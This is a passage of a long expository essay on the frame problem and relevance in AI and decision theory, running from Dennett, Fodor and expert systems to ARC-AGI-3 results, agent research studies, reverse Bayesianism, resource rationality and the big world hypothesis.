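The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot finishes proving that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it stays outside the room because it is still identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

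Reiter's axioms would not help the second robot. It already has a correct and compact way to prove that the walls will stay the same colour, and its mistake is to spend time proving something irrelevant. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that the term has come to cover philosophical objections that are "merely superficially related". He is right that these are separate problems, so solving the logical one does not answer the philosophical objections.

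Jerry Fodor compared the wider problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. He argued that almost anything a person knows might bear on a question, as it can in science. An engineer who wrote rules about what is relevant would have to make them depend on the situation. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. Hubert Dreyfus, who began his criticism of AI in a 1965 paper for RAND, argued that this leads to a regress, because the robot can recognise the situation only by picking out its relevant features, and it has to recognise a wider situation to tell which features those are.

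Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress because they are already familiar with the situations they live in and respond to them skilfully without consulting rules. In his view, AI had succeeded only in chess and in miniature worlds where the designers had decided in advance which facts were relevant. These are small worlds, like the omelette problem.

McDermott sensibly replied that people overlook spoons too, so a robot that sometimes stops thinking too soon would be no worse than a person. Fodor answered that this does not explain where the robot should stop. His objection is a good one against someone who claims to have a theory of the mind, but it is weaker against an engineer, who needs a stopping point that usually works and may not care whether anyone can justify it. For a robot, deciding what to search for is also a bigger obstacle than the size of its memory. A search engine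 can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to think of searching for that combination.

Fodor also defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. No engineer would put fridgeons in a robot's vocabulary, because she already knows which properties are worth naming. She has therefore done part of the work of deciding what is relevant before the robot starts.

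### Good advice about meningitis

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, an early expert system that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. An expert system applies rules taken from specialists, and MYCIN had about 500. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from possible diagnoses and prompted the doctor for the facts its rules required. It did not have to work out what was relevant, because the specialists had settled that when they supplied the rules.

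Victor Yu and colleagues published the best-known evaluation of MYCIN in 1979, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten recommendations for each, from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists judged every recommendation without knowing where it came from. They found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for a medical student.

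Each source received 80 ratings, and MYCIN led the best specialist by 52 acceptable ratings to 50. That lead is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the result is good evidence that it was as good. The judges also disagreed widely about what counted as acceptable, so the result is less clear-cut than a score on a test with an answer key.

McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if a doctor told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before. MYCIN had no rules about dying or about events that take time, so it was useful only to someone who already knew about these things.

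Companies built many expert systems in the 1980s, and some saved their owners a lot of money. Digital Equipment's XCON, which checked orders for computers, grew to thousands of rules, and its engineers had to keep revising them as the company released new products. Critics called such programs brittle because they failed abruptly and without warning just outside their subject. Douglas Lenat liked to say that if someone described a rusty old car to a program for diagnosing skin diseases, it might conclude that the car had measles. The program's list of diagnoses contained only diseases, so, like the learner whose hypotheses left out the fair coin, it could only choose the best of the answers it had.

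### Writing down common sense

Lenat thought more knowledge would solve the problem. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once or that people stay dead after they die. He hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 350 person-years. By the late 2010s his company had spent well over a thousand and had entered tens of millions of statements.

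Cyc's engineers dealt with the problem of relevance partly by dividing its knowledge into thousands of contexts. This let Cyc accept both that Dracula is a vampire, in a discussion of novels, and that vampires do not exist, in a discussion of biology. It also let Cyc search one part of its knowledge at a time. General-purpose deduction was still too slow, so the engineers added many methods for particular kinds of question. These are reasonable engineering solutions, but something still has to select the right context, and Dreyfus said that this step would lead to a regress.

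Cyc found paying customers, including hospitals that used it to search patient records, but it never became able to teach itself most of what it needed. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* notes that Cyc has often attracted harsh criticism for its "rather unimpressive results" given its huge resources. Its defenders answer that, unlike most AI systems, Cyc can show each step of an argument and where each premise came from. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this case in 2023, shortly before Lenat died, and argued that language models should learn from Cyc or work alongside it.

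Cyc is hard for outsiders to judge because most of it is private, and one project's failure doesn't prove that its goal is impossible. But Cyc went far past the amount of knowledge that Lenat had predicted would be enough, and it still didn't become a general reasoner. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reaches a similar conclusion about the logic-based AI of the 1970s and 1980s as a whole.

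### From mathematics to other subjects

Current large language models can normally say what happens to a spoon when someone lifts the cup it is in, even though nobody has written axioms about cups for them. So Dreyfus's objection to hand-written rules of relevance does not apply to them directly. Some philosophers think the frame problem also arises for neural networks, but they can no longer point to a missing rule.

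A narrower worry has replaced it, which is that skill at formal problems might not carry over to anything else. Developers train models heavily on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but both are small worlds.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not become better at other things. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right, a method called reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

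| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, following instructions and similar | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.)

Imitation improved the model's mathematics but badly damaged its conversation. Reinforcement learning improved all three averages. However, the gains in other reasoning are less general than they look, because most of the improvement comes from a single planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored above 65. That test is mostly yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so 10.7 is worse than guessing, and the original model probably failed to give its answers in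 the right form. Without that test, imitation raised the other-reasoning average by only about 1 point and reinforcement learning raised it by 9 to 10.

Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and word choice much less than imitation did, so part of its advantage may be that it does less harm to what the model had already learned. All twelve tests have answers that a computer can mark, so the experiment is evidence that practice on some checkable problems can help with others, at least in one fairly small model. It did not test whether the model can pick out what matters when nobody has set a question.

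Much larger models have had surprising gaps too. Tenenbaum (2026) reports in *Language Is Not All You Need* that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, but scored less than 75 per cent on a contest for children in third and fourth grade. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) draw a more lasting lesson in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, arguing that excellent results on one type of task do not justify assuming broad ability, and that a few bizarre mistakes do not disprove it, because an AI system's strengths may not come in the combinations familiar in people.

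### Games without instructions

The research foundation ARC Prize designed a test, ARC-AGI-3, that comes closer to the problem of relevance. In its games, the player sees a grid of coloured squares and must find out, without instructions, what each move does, which objects matter and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and an AI system scores well only if it solves them in about as few moves as people need.

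According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8 per cent on these games. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on a public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the model was the same in both tests.

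In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model with both kinds of harness. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, and 99.9 per cent in the other, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long records. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

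The standard harness poses a small relevance problem, because the model has to choose which facts to write down for later before it knows the rules. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6 per cent when it did not depend on such notes, and its score was lower by more than a third when it did. But poor selection may not explain the drop, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and a person would also play badly if someone kept wiping her memory. Summarising a long record also requires selection, and Astra did that almost perfectly.

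With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. That is too few for it to have found the rules by trying every possibility in the game, but we cannot tell from the number of moves how many possibilities it considered between moves.

Other companies have caught up. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These figures may come from the more generous kind of harness, so they are not comparable with Astra's 62.7. The same list gives Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which the system infers a rule from a few worked examples, but 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may also explain some of that gap, but it suggests that a system can be very good at finding the rule behind examples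 chosen for it and still be poor at finding useful examples for itself.

These results are hard to reconcile with the old view that machines succeed only when a designer has told them which facts matter. They do not refute Fodor, because everything relevant to a game has appeared somewhere on a small grid. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the foundation's games make the same demands on an agent as real-world tasks. Its September report is more cautious, describing the games as deterministic, with fixed goals, and accepting that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

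### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose a task with no such boundary. They obtained the research questions behind two unpublished papers about AI and gave each one to an agent, a language model (here Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) that can run programs and use the internet. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

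The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Many of the agents' failures came from not seeing what mattered. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found most of the serious faults that the human graders found later, such as conclusions that depended on a few hand-picked examples. The reviewers listed these faults among many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents usually added a caveat or narrowed the claim when they should have designed a better experiment.

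The agents also stopped exploring too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and then spent the remaining days arguing that no method of that kind would work. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Like Dennett's third robot, which thought for too long, they had trouble judging when to stop deliberating.

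This very small study covers two questions and five runs, including two early trials. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which might have affected how they interpreted the results. The team repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same failures appeared, although this agent found a more realistic dataset.

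Both models are older than those that have mastered ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly at the games. The gap between results on the games and results on the research questions may therefore be partly a gap between newer and older models. Testing this would require giving the research questions to a newer model.

### Logic after learning

Astra's notes on the games look like the sentences that McCarthy wanted a program to have. ARC Prize describes a compact symbolic shorthand for objects, positions and rules, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that another model, Claude Opus 5, translated the games into algebra. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote programs to find its way through a maze, to fight, to predict the movements of guards, and to check its predictions against the game.

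So a system that nobody built as a logical theory may still produce something like one when it is useful. The system does this after learning which objects and rules matter, whereas McCarthy's program needed an engineer to provide them at the start. This is a good argument for logic as a tool, but it doesn't show whether the network does anything like deduction before it writes its notes, because the notes record only the results.

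A system without any neural network can also make some progress on new puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for the shortest set of instructions that would produce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. GPT-6.2 has scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at far greater cost. The program relies on pattern-matchers that its designers based on human "core knowledge", so the designers had already decided some of what was relevant. Case and Danger found that the program and a neural network did better together than either did alone, and they do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

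Tenenbaum makes the most ambitious case for keeping a formal model at the centre. He wants to start with an agent that represents the world in probabilistic programs, which combine symbolic rules with probabilities. The agent would choose actions by their expected utility. A language model would translate what people say into such programs, and the agent would then calculate what is likely to be true or worth doing. He says that researchers have built the main parts only on a small scale. The formal part guarantees that the calculation is sound, but the agent can use only what the translation puts into the program. If a sentence is about a cup and the translation leaves out the spoon, the agent will lose track of the spoon, as the old robots did.

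The omission would at least be visible in the formal part, since anyone who reads Reiter's axiom for colour can see that it leaves out the pot of paint. A trained network may well give the right answer about the pot, but an engineer has no list to read to find out what the network will leave out.

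## Extending decision theory to unknown possibilities and costly thinking

A person drawing up a decision table can overlook a spoon or a pot of paint as easily as a program can. Some decision theorists accept this and think they should extend the theory rather than abandon it. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) considers the standard theory essentially correct for someone who knows all her options and every relevant possibility, and can judge precisely how likely and desirable each possibility is. People are rarely in that position, so he wants a theory of how they should reason when they are not.

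Bradley's principles require only consistency, not particular beliefs or values. Anyone using an enlarged theory must therefore still supply some beliefs and values in advance, and the fewer she has to supply, the further the theory applies beyond small worlds.

### Worst cases in Ellsberg's urn

Theorists have had the most success with ambiguity, where only the probabilities are unknown. In Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability of black fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third.

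In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, called maxmin expected utility, that permits both choices. A person keeps a set of probabilities, works out each bet's expected utility under each one, and chooses the bet whose lowest expected utility is highest. For this urn, the set might cover every number of black balls from 0 to 60. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has 0, a bet's expected utility is its chance of winning.

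| Winning colours | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Average with weight 0.6 on the lowest | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Red or yellow | 0.33 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ranking the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning puts red above black (0.33 against 0) and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow" (0.67 against 0.33), which matches the choices people usually make.

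The rule can also lead to absurdly cautious choices. Since there might be no black balls at all, a person following it would choose a ticket that pays one penny on red over a ticket that pays £1,000 on black. If she could rule out urns with fewer than 10 black balls, the £1,000 ticket would be worth at least £111 on average. Her choice depends heavily on which probabilities she puts in the set, and the rule doesn't specify which ones to include. Bradley also works with sets of probabilities, but he argues that people must take into account how confident they are in their judgements.

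Binmore's proposal for large worlds, *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), considers the best case as well as the worst. It starts from events that have ordinary probabilities, here red and "black or yellow". Any other event has a lower probability, that of the largest of these events inside it, and an upper probability, that of the smallest of these events containing it. For black these are 0 and two thirds. The value of the event is a weighted average of the two, known as the Hurwicz criterion. A weight of 0.6 on the lower probability produces the usual choices, as the table shows. But the paper argues that only equal weights are rational, so a person should be indifferent between red and black.

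Equal weights do have one clear advantage, which is that the values of opposite bets add up to their guaranteed payout. A £1 ticket on black and a £1 ticket on "red or yellow" together always pay £1, because exactly one of them must win. With equal weights, the tickets are worth 33 and 67 pence. With a weight of 0.6 on the lower probability, they are worth only 27 and 60 pence, so someone who considered each sale separately might sell a certain £1 for 87 pence. She would avoid this loss if she considered both tickets together, so the example does not prove that caution is irrational. Drechsler argues that aversion to ambiguity is permissible when the ambiguity is objective.

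The equal-weights formula is also less sensitive to an incomplete list of colours. Suppose someone points out that the 60 unknown balls might include white ones. A Bayesian who treats black, yellow and white alike would lower her probability of black from one third to two ninths. The formula still gives black one third, because its lower and upper probabilities have not changed. But it also gives yellow and white one third each, so anyone who bought tickets on all three at those prices would pay £1 for a bet that wins two times in three. A person using the formula must also be able to name the event she is valuing and know that exactly 30 balls are red.

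### When missing details do no harm

A person can sometimes make the right choice without knowing which possibilities she has overlooked. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) compare a decision-maker who is unaware of some possibilities with a fully aware version of herself, and ask when both would make the same choice. One of their examples is a woman in Houston deciding whether to buy flood insurance.

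They give two conditions that are sufficient together. The matters she has considered must be statistically independent of those she has not, and her utility must have the form

u(total) = u(r) + u(x) + k × u(r) × u(x)

where r is the result of what she has considered, x is the result of everything else, and k is a constant that keeps 1 + k × u(x) and 1 + k × u(r) positive. Suppose insurance is worth 5 to her on average, going without is worth 3, and k is 0.1. If everything else is worth 10, the totals are 20 and 16. If it is worth 2, they are 8 and 5.6. The unconsidered matters change the size of insurance's advantage but never reverse it. Without independence they might, because the advantage could shrink in exactly the years when she needs to make a claim. (If k is 0, the advantage is always the same and she does not need independence.)

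If she has not considered that a hurricane large enough to flood the whole city might bankrupt her insurer, both conditions fail, because the bankruptcy depends on the storm and destroys the value of the policy. They also fail for the manager whose launch attracted a rival, because the rival entered only in a good market and turned her gain into a loss.

Under conditions that Grant and Quiggin call quite stringent, telling a decision maker about more possibilities only gives her more to calculate. The conditions hold, for example, if she cares only about money, becoming richer would not change her attitude to a gamble, and the sums she has overlooked are independent of the ones she is considering. Telling her may help if the conditions fail.

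The theorem explains why some small worlds work, but she cannot use it to test her own because she cannot check whether unknown matters are independent of known ones. In Grant and Quiggin's framework, she cannot even be certain that there is anything she is unaware of, though past surprises may give her good reason to believe so. They suggest that she could then use several sets of probabilities, or supplement expected utility with rules based on experience, such as the precautionary principle.

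### Adding a possibility

When she does discover something new, she has to fit it into her existing beliefs. Bayes' rule does not cover this, because it only revises the probabilities of possibilities already on the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, explain it using a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. A customer thinks tonight's film is either German or French and that German is twice as likely, so her probabilities are two thirds and one third. Suppose she then realises that it could be Italian. Karni and Vierø's rule requires that

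P₊(German) / P₊(French) = P(German) / P(French)

where P₊ is her probability after the discovery. If she gives Italian a probability of 0.1, German gets 0.6 and French 0.3. If she gives it 0.4, they get 0.4 and 0.2. The odds are 2 to 1 in either case.

Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism. Their rule preserves the odds between the existing possibilities when a new one is added, just as Bayes' rule preserves the odds between the remaining possibilities when some are ruled out. If she later learns that the film is not Italian, Bayes' rule returns her probabilities to two thirds and one third.

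The rule does not tell her whether Italian should get 0.1 or 0.4. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice. The rule also cannot apply to every pair of statements. If Italian gets 0.1, the odds of "German" against "not German" fall from 2:1 to 1.5:1, so Steele and Stefánsson state the rule only for simple statements without "not".

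Their main objection is that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. In one of their examples, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work, and becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Suppose he previously thought they were nine times as likely to be just friends as to be having an affair. He gives a secret visit a 36 per cent chance if they are having an affair and 1 per cent if they are not. Seeing the visit then multiplies the odds of an affair by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1.

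Then someone mentions that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. If this raises the chance of a secret visit between friends to 8 per cent, the odds on an affair should fall to 1 to 2. Reverse Bayesianism would wrongly keep them at 4 to 1. Steele and Stefánsson argue that physicists were in a similar position when Einstein's theory of relativity changed their confidence in older claims about the speed of light.

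Splitting a known possibility into finer ones can have the same effect. Suppose the cinema customer thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely, then realises that films differ in how difficult their language is. She is 80 per cent sure that the owner would choose easy language, and she thinks 70 per cent of easy films are thrillers but 30 per cent of difficult ones are. Her probability of a thriller should then rise from 50 to 62 per cent.

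A defender could say that the man with the suspicions learns in two steps, first adding the party to his list without changing the old odds, then realising what it implies. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the second change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process in two, in response to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. He argues that we need a theory of how people revise their picture of what is possible before we can state a rule for extending their beliefs to it. That seems right, but most of the difficulty in the party example lies in that revision, because the man has to realise that a party would explain the visit, and he can't work that out from a rule about odds.

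Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in the restricted models its supporters use. The rule is also harder to test than it looks from its formula. Schipper (2025) shows that someone who is slightly unsure of her original probabilities may seem to break the rule even though she follows it. This is because she applies the rule to several sets of probabilities at once, and discovering a new possibility can change which set she trusts most.

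Someone who reveals a new possibility may have a motive for doing so. If a car dealer mentions that a rival's gearbox might fail, the customer should consider why the dealer brought it up. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the possibilities that the newly aware person cannot rule out after considering the other side's incentives.

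### Probabilities for kinds not yet seen

People can also expect surprises without being able to describe them. In *Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) notes that standard models of learning use a fixed set of concepts. Even reinforcement learning, which needs no list of states, assumes that the learner knows the available acts and outcomes. Huttegger contrasts such a learner with one imagined by the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, a newcomer to the world who sees the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will return. He examines models that allow for new concepts.

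Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, connects one family of such models to decision theory. After T observations,

chance of a new kind = (α × number of kinds seen + θ) / (T + θ)

chance of a particular known kind = (times seen − α) / (T + θ)

A larger θ means the observer expects more novelty from the start, and a larger α means past novelties make her expect more of them. Suppose a birdwatcher on an unfamiliar island has seen ten birds of four species, and that θ is 1. If α is 0, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. If α is 0.5, it is 3 in 11, or 27 per cent. She can calculate this chance without knowing the name of any species she has not seen. When a new species appears, the relative odds of the species she had already seen stay the same, so these formulas satisfy reverse Bayesianism. Schipper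 also shows how to infer α and θ from a person's choices between bets.

With α at 0 and θ at 1, a European who had seen 1,000 swans, all white, would give the next one a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a new kind, which is much better than ruling it out. But the formulas assume that the observer makes every observation in a similar way, so that the order of familiar and new kinds makes no difference. The explorers who found black swans had sailed to Australia, and the formulas give no way to calculate how much that voyage should have raised the probability of seeing a new kind.

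The observer must also be able to tell whether two things are of the same kind. The formulas give her a probability for the new kind but no utility. A manager could use them to estimate how often an unfamiliar type of competitor will appear, but not how much it will cost her.

### A courier with six parcels

Even when every possibility is listed, working out the best choice may take more time and effort than it is worth, as with the bet on a remote digit of pi. Resource rationality, a standard that the psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out in 2020, holds that a person should use the procedure with the best expected result after subtracting the value of the time and effort it takes. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the value of a computation in the same way, as the expected improvement in the decision minus the value of the time and effort spent deliberating.

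Suppose a courier has six parcels, which she can deliver in 720 different orders. Checking one order on a map takes her 15 seconds. She could check all of them, check 80 promising ones, or drive to the nearest remaining address each time. The driving times in the table are what she can expect on average.

| Method | Planning (minutes) | Driving per day (minutes) | Total for one day | Total for 250 days on the same round |
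|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest address next | 1 | 130 | 131 | 32,501 |
| Check 80 orders | 20 | 120 | 140 | 30,020 |
| Check all 720 | 180 | 115 | 295 | 28,930 |

For a single day, a driver does best with the rough method, even though it produces the longest drive. If she has the same round every day for more than 32 days, she should find the exact answer.

In *Rationality as Relevance Realization*, Riedl (2022) uses this approach to reconcile psychologists who measure people against the axioms with those who defend simple rules. A rule that looks like a bias when we ignore the time thinking takes may be the best one available.

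### Deciding how to decide

To use the table, the courier needs to know how long each method takes and how good a route it finds. If working this out for a single day's round took her 15 minutes, she would lose more than the 9 minutes that separate the two quicker methods. She would need another estimate to decide whether those 15 minutes were worth spending, and so on, in the endless regression that Savage feared.

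The regress undermines resource rationality as advice but not as a standard. The nearest-address method is quickest for one day whether or not the courier sees the table, and she may use it out of habit or because a colleague taught her. Engineers can also limit the regress by designing agents that use very little computation to decide how to think. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) recommends that these decisions use much less computation than an agent's ordinary ones, and that designers count this computation unless it is negligible. But a habit or quick rule that worked on old rounds may lead to a bad choice on an unfamiliar one.

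Critics can also ask where the theorist gets the figures. If the courier spends 20 minutes planning a single day's round, she seems to have made a mistake, unless a minute of planning bothers her only a third as much as a minute of driving, perhaps because she likes maps. The three totals then become about 130, 127 and 175, and checking 80 orders is best. A theorist who decides how much planning bothers her after seeing what she does can make almost anything look rational. He could avoid this by measuring her dislike of planning separately, for example by finding out how much she would pay to avoid it, or by using the same figure to predict what she will do when she gets the same round for a month.

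The theorist also supplies the environment. None of the three methods can account for a road closed for a marathon, because they all use the same map, which doesn't show the closure. Riedl thinks resource rationality reaches its limit here, since something must turn a large world into a small one before anyone can compare how much effort each method takes. The approach improves on expected utility by including the effort of thinking, but it takes the problem as given in much the same way.

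### Machines with a budget

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had the designer, rather than the agent, choose the agent's method. In 1995 they defined a program as bounded optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. A drone with a slow processor might do best with a program that finds a decent path in a tenth of a second, because the drone could hit a tree while a more thorough program was still searching for the shortest path. With a faster processor, the more thorough program might be better.

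The drone does not have to decide how to decide, so it faces no regress. But its designer needs to know what environments the drone will operate in, and finding the best program may be far harder than any problem the program will have to solve.

Language models can now vary how much they reason about each question, so the courier's problem applies to them too. Suppose a model can use 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on three problems. The hardest would take 8,000 tokens, and the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The other two would take 3,000 each, and the model has a 90% chance of solving each one. If it starts with the hardest, it will solve 0.5 problems on average, because the remaining 2,000 tokens are too few for another. If it skips the hardest, it will solve 1.8 on average.

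*R³-Bench* (2026) tests models on sets of problems with a shared token budget and compares the results with each model's performance on the problems individually. It finds that models misallocate their tokens and fail under the shared budget on problems they had solved in isolation, so these failures don't reflect a lack of ability.

Training can help models decide how much to reason. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and whether it was worth attempting, then used reinforcement learning to improve their choices under a strict limit. In its most favourable mathematics result, the method scored 417 per cent higher than the best alternative built on the same model. Under a tight limit, however, a method that uses its whole allowance on the first few problems can score so low that a moderate gain over it becomes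 a very large percentage.

Both studies fix the problems, the marks and the price of a token in advance. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) considers a case in which the request changes while the system is working on it. A system that starts early may save time or have to discard its work.

An agent that uses other software may not learn what its actions cost until it has exceeded its budget. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives the example of an agent that detects a fault in a company's cloud computing service and starts buying capacity and running tests. He recommends building such systems around Simon's bounded rationality, with budgets that an agent reasons about before it acts. But he notes that older planning programs searched within a model that engineers had written, whereas these agents must work out as they go which observations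 matter and what a tool will do. An agent cannot accurately weigh the cost of an action if it does not yet know what the action does. Foster does not test whether such budgets would work.

### Agents smaller than their environment

No designer can list everything an agent will encounter in the open world. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018) had described the opposite case, in which an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every possible course of action.

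A small agent has to choose what to remember and what to forget. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) takes the hypothesis to mean that learning is tracking a changing world, not memorising it. Suppose a bakery sold about 100 loaves a day for 100 days and has sold about 150 a day for the last 20. The average over all 120 days is 108, a bad forecast for tomorrow, while the average over the last ten days is 150. But if demand had stayed constant and daily sales typically varied by 20 loaves, the long average would be off by about 2 loaves and the short one by about 6. How much to forget therefore depends on how long conditions last, and the paper works out this trade-off mathematically for simple learners.

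The baker can track demand without listing everything that might change it. But she still has to decide how quickly to discount older data, and someone has already decided to measure demand by counting loaves.

Earlier researchers often modelled a small agent by limiting its memory or computing power. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such limits can be arbitrary, and instead make the agent part of its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own present colour and those of its eight neighbours. This rule is enough to run any computer program, so a finite patch of cells could in principle be an agent, and the grid would extend beyond it however large the patch was.

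Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is always constrained by its capacity. They also propose a goal for it, interactivity, which rewards behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past experience. An agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, standard deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums of their inputs, achieved more interactivity as they grew.

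The proof that the agent is smaller than its world is more general than the conclusion that it should never stop learning. In the experiments, the researchers measured interactivity by how much continued learning reduced the agent's prediction errors compared with a copy that had stopped, so an agent that stops learning gains nothing on this measure by definition. But a thermostat in an infinite world could stop learning and still keep a room at 20 degrees. The case for continual learning therefore depends on what the agent is for as well as the size of its world.

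Some researchers doubt that the world is too big to model. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts Javed and Sutton's view with the platonic representation hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. If this hypothesis is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation should be able to act in the real world without further training.

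The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to. A large network might learn how cups, spoons and traffic generally behave and need no further training on them. But the courier's agent would still have to find out which road is closed this morning, because its earlier training could not have included that information.

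## Simple rules matched to their environments

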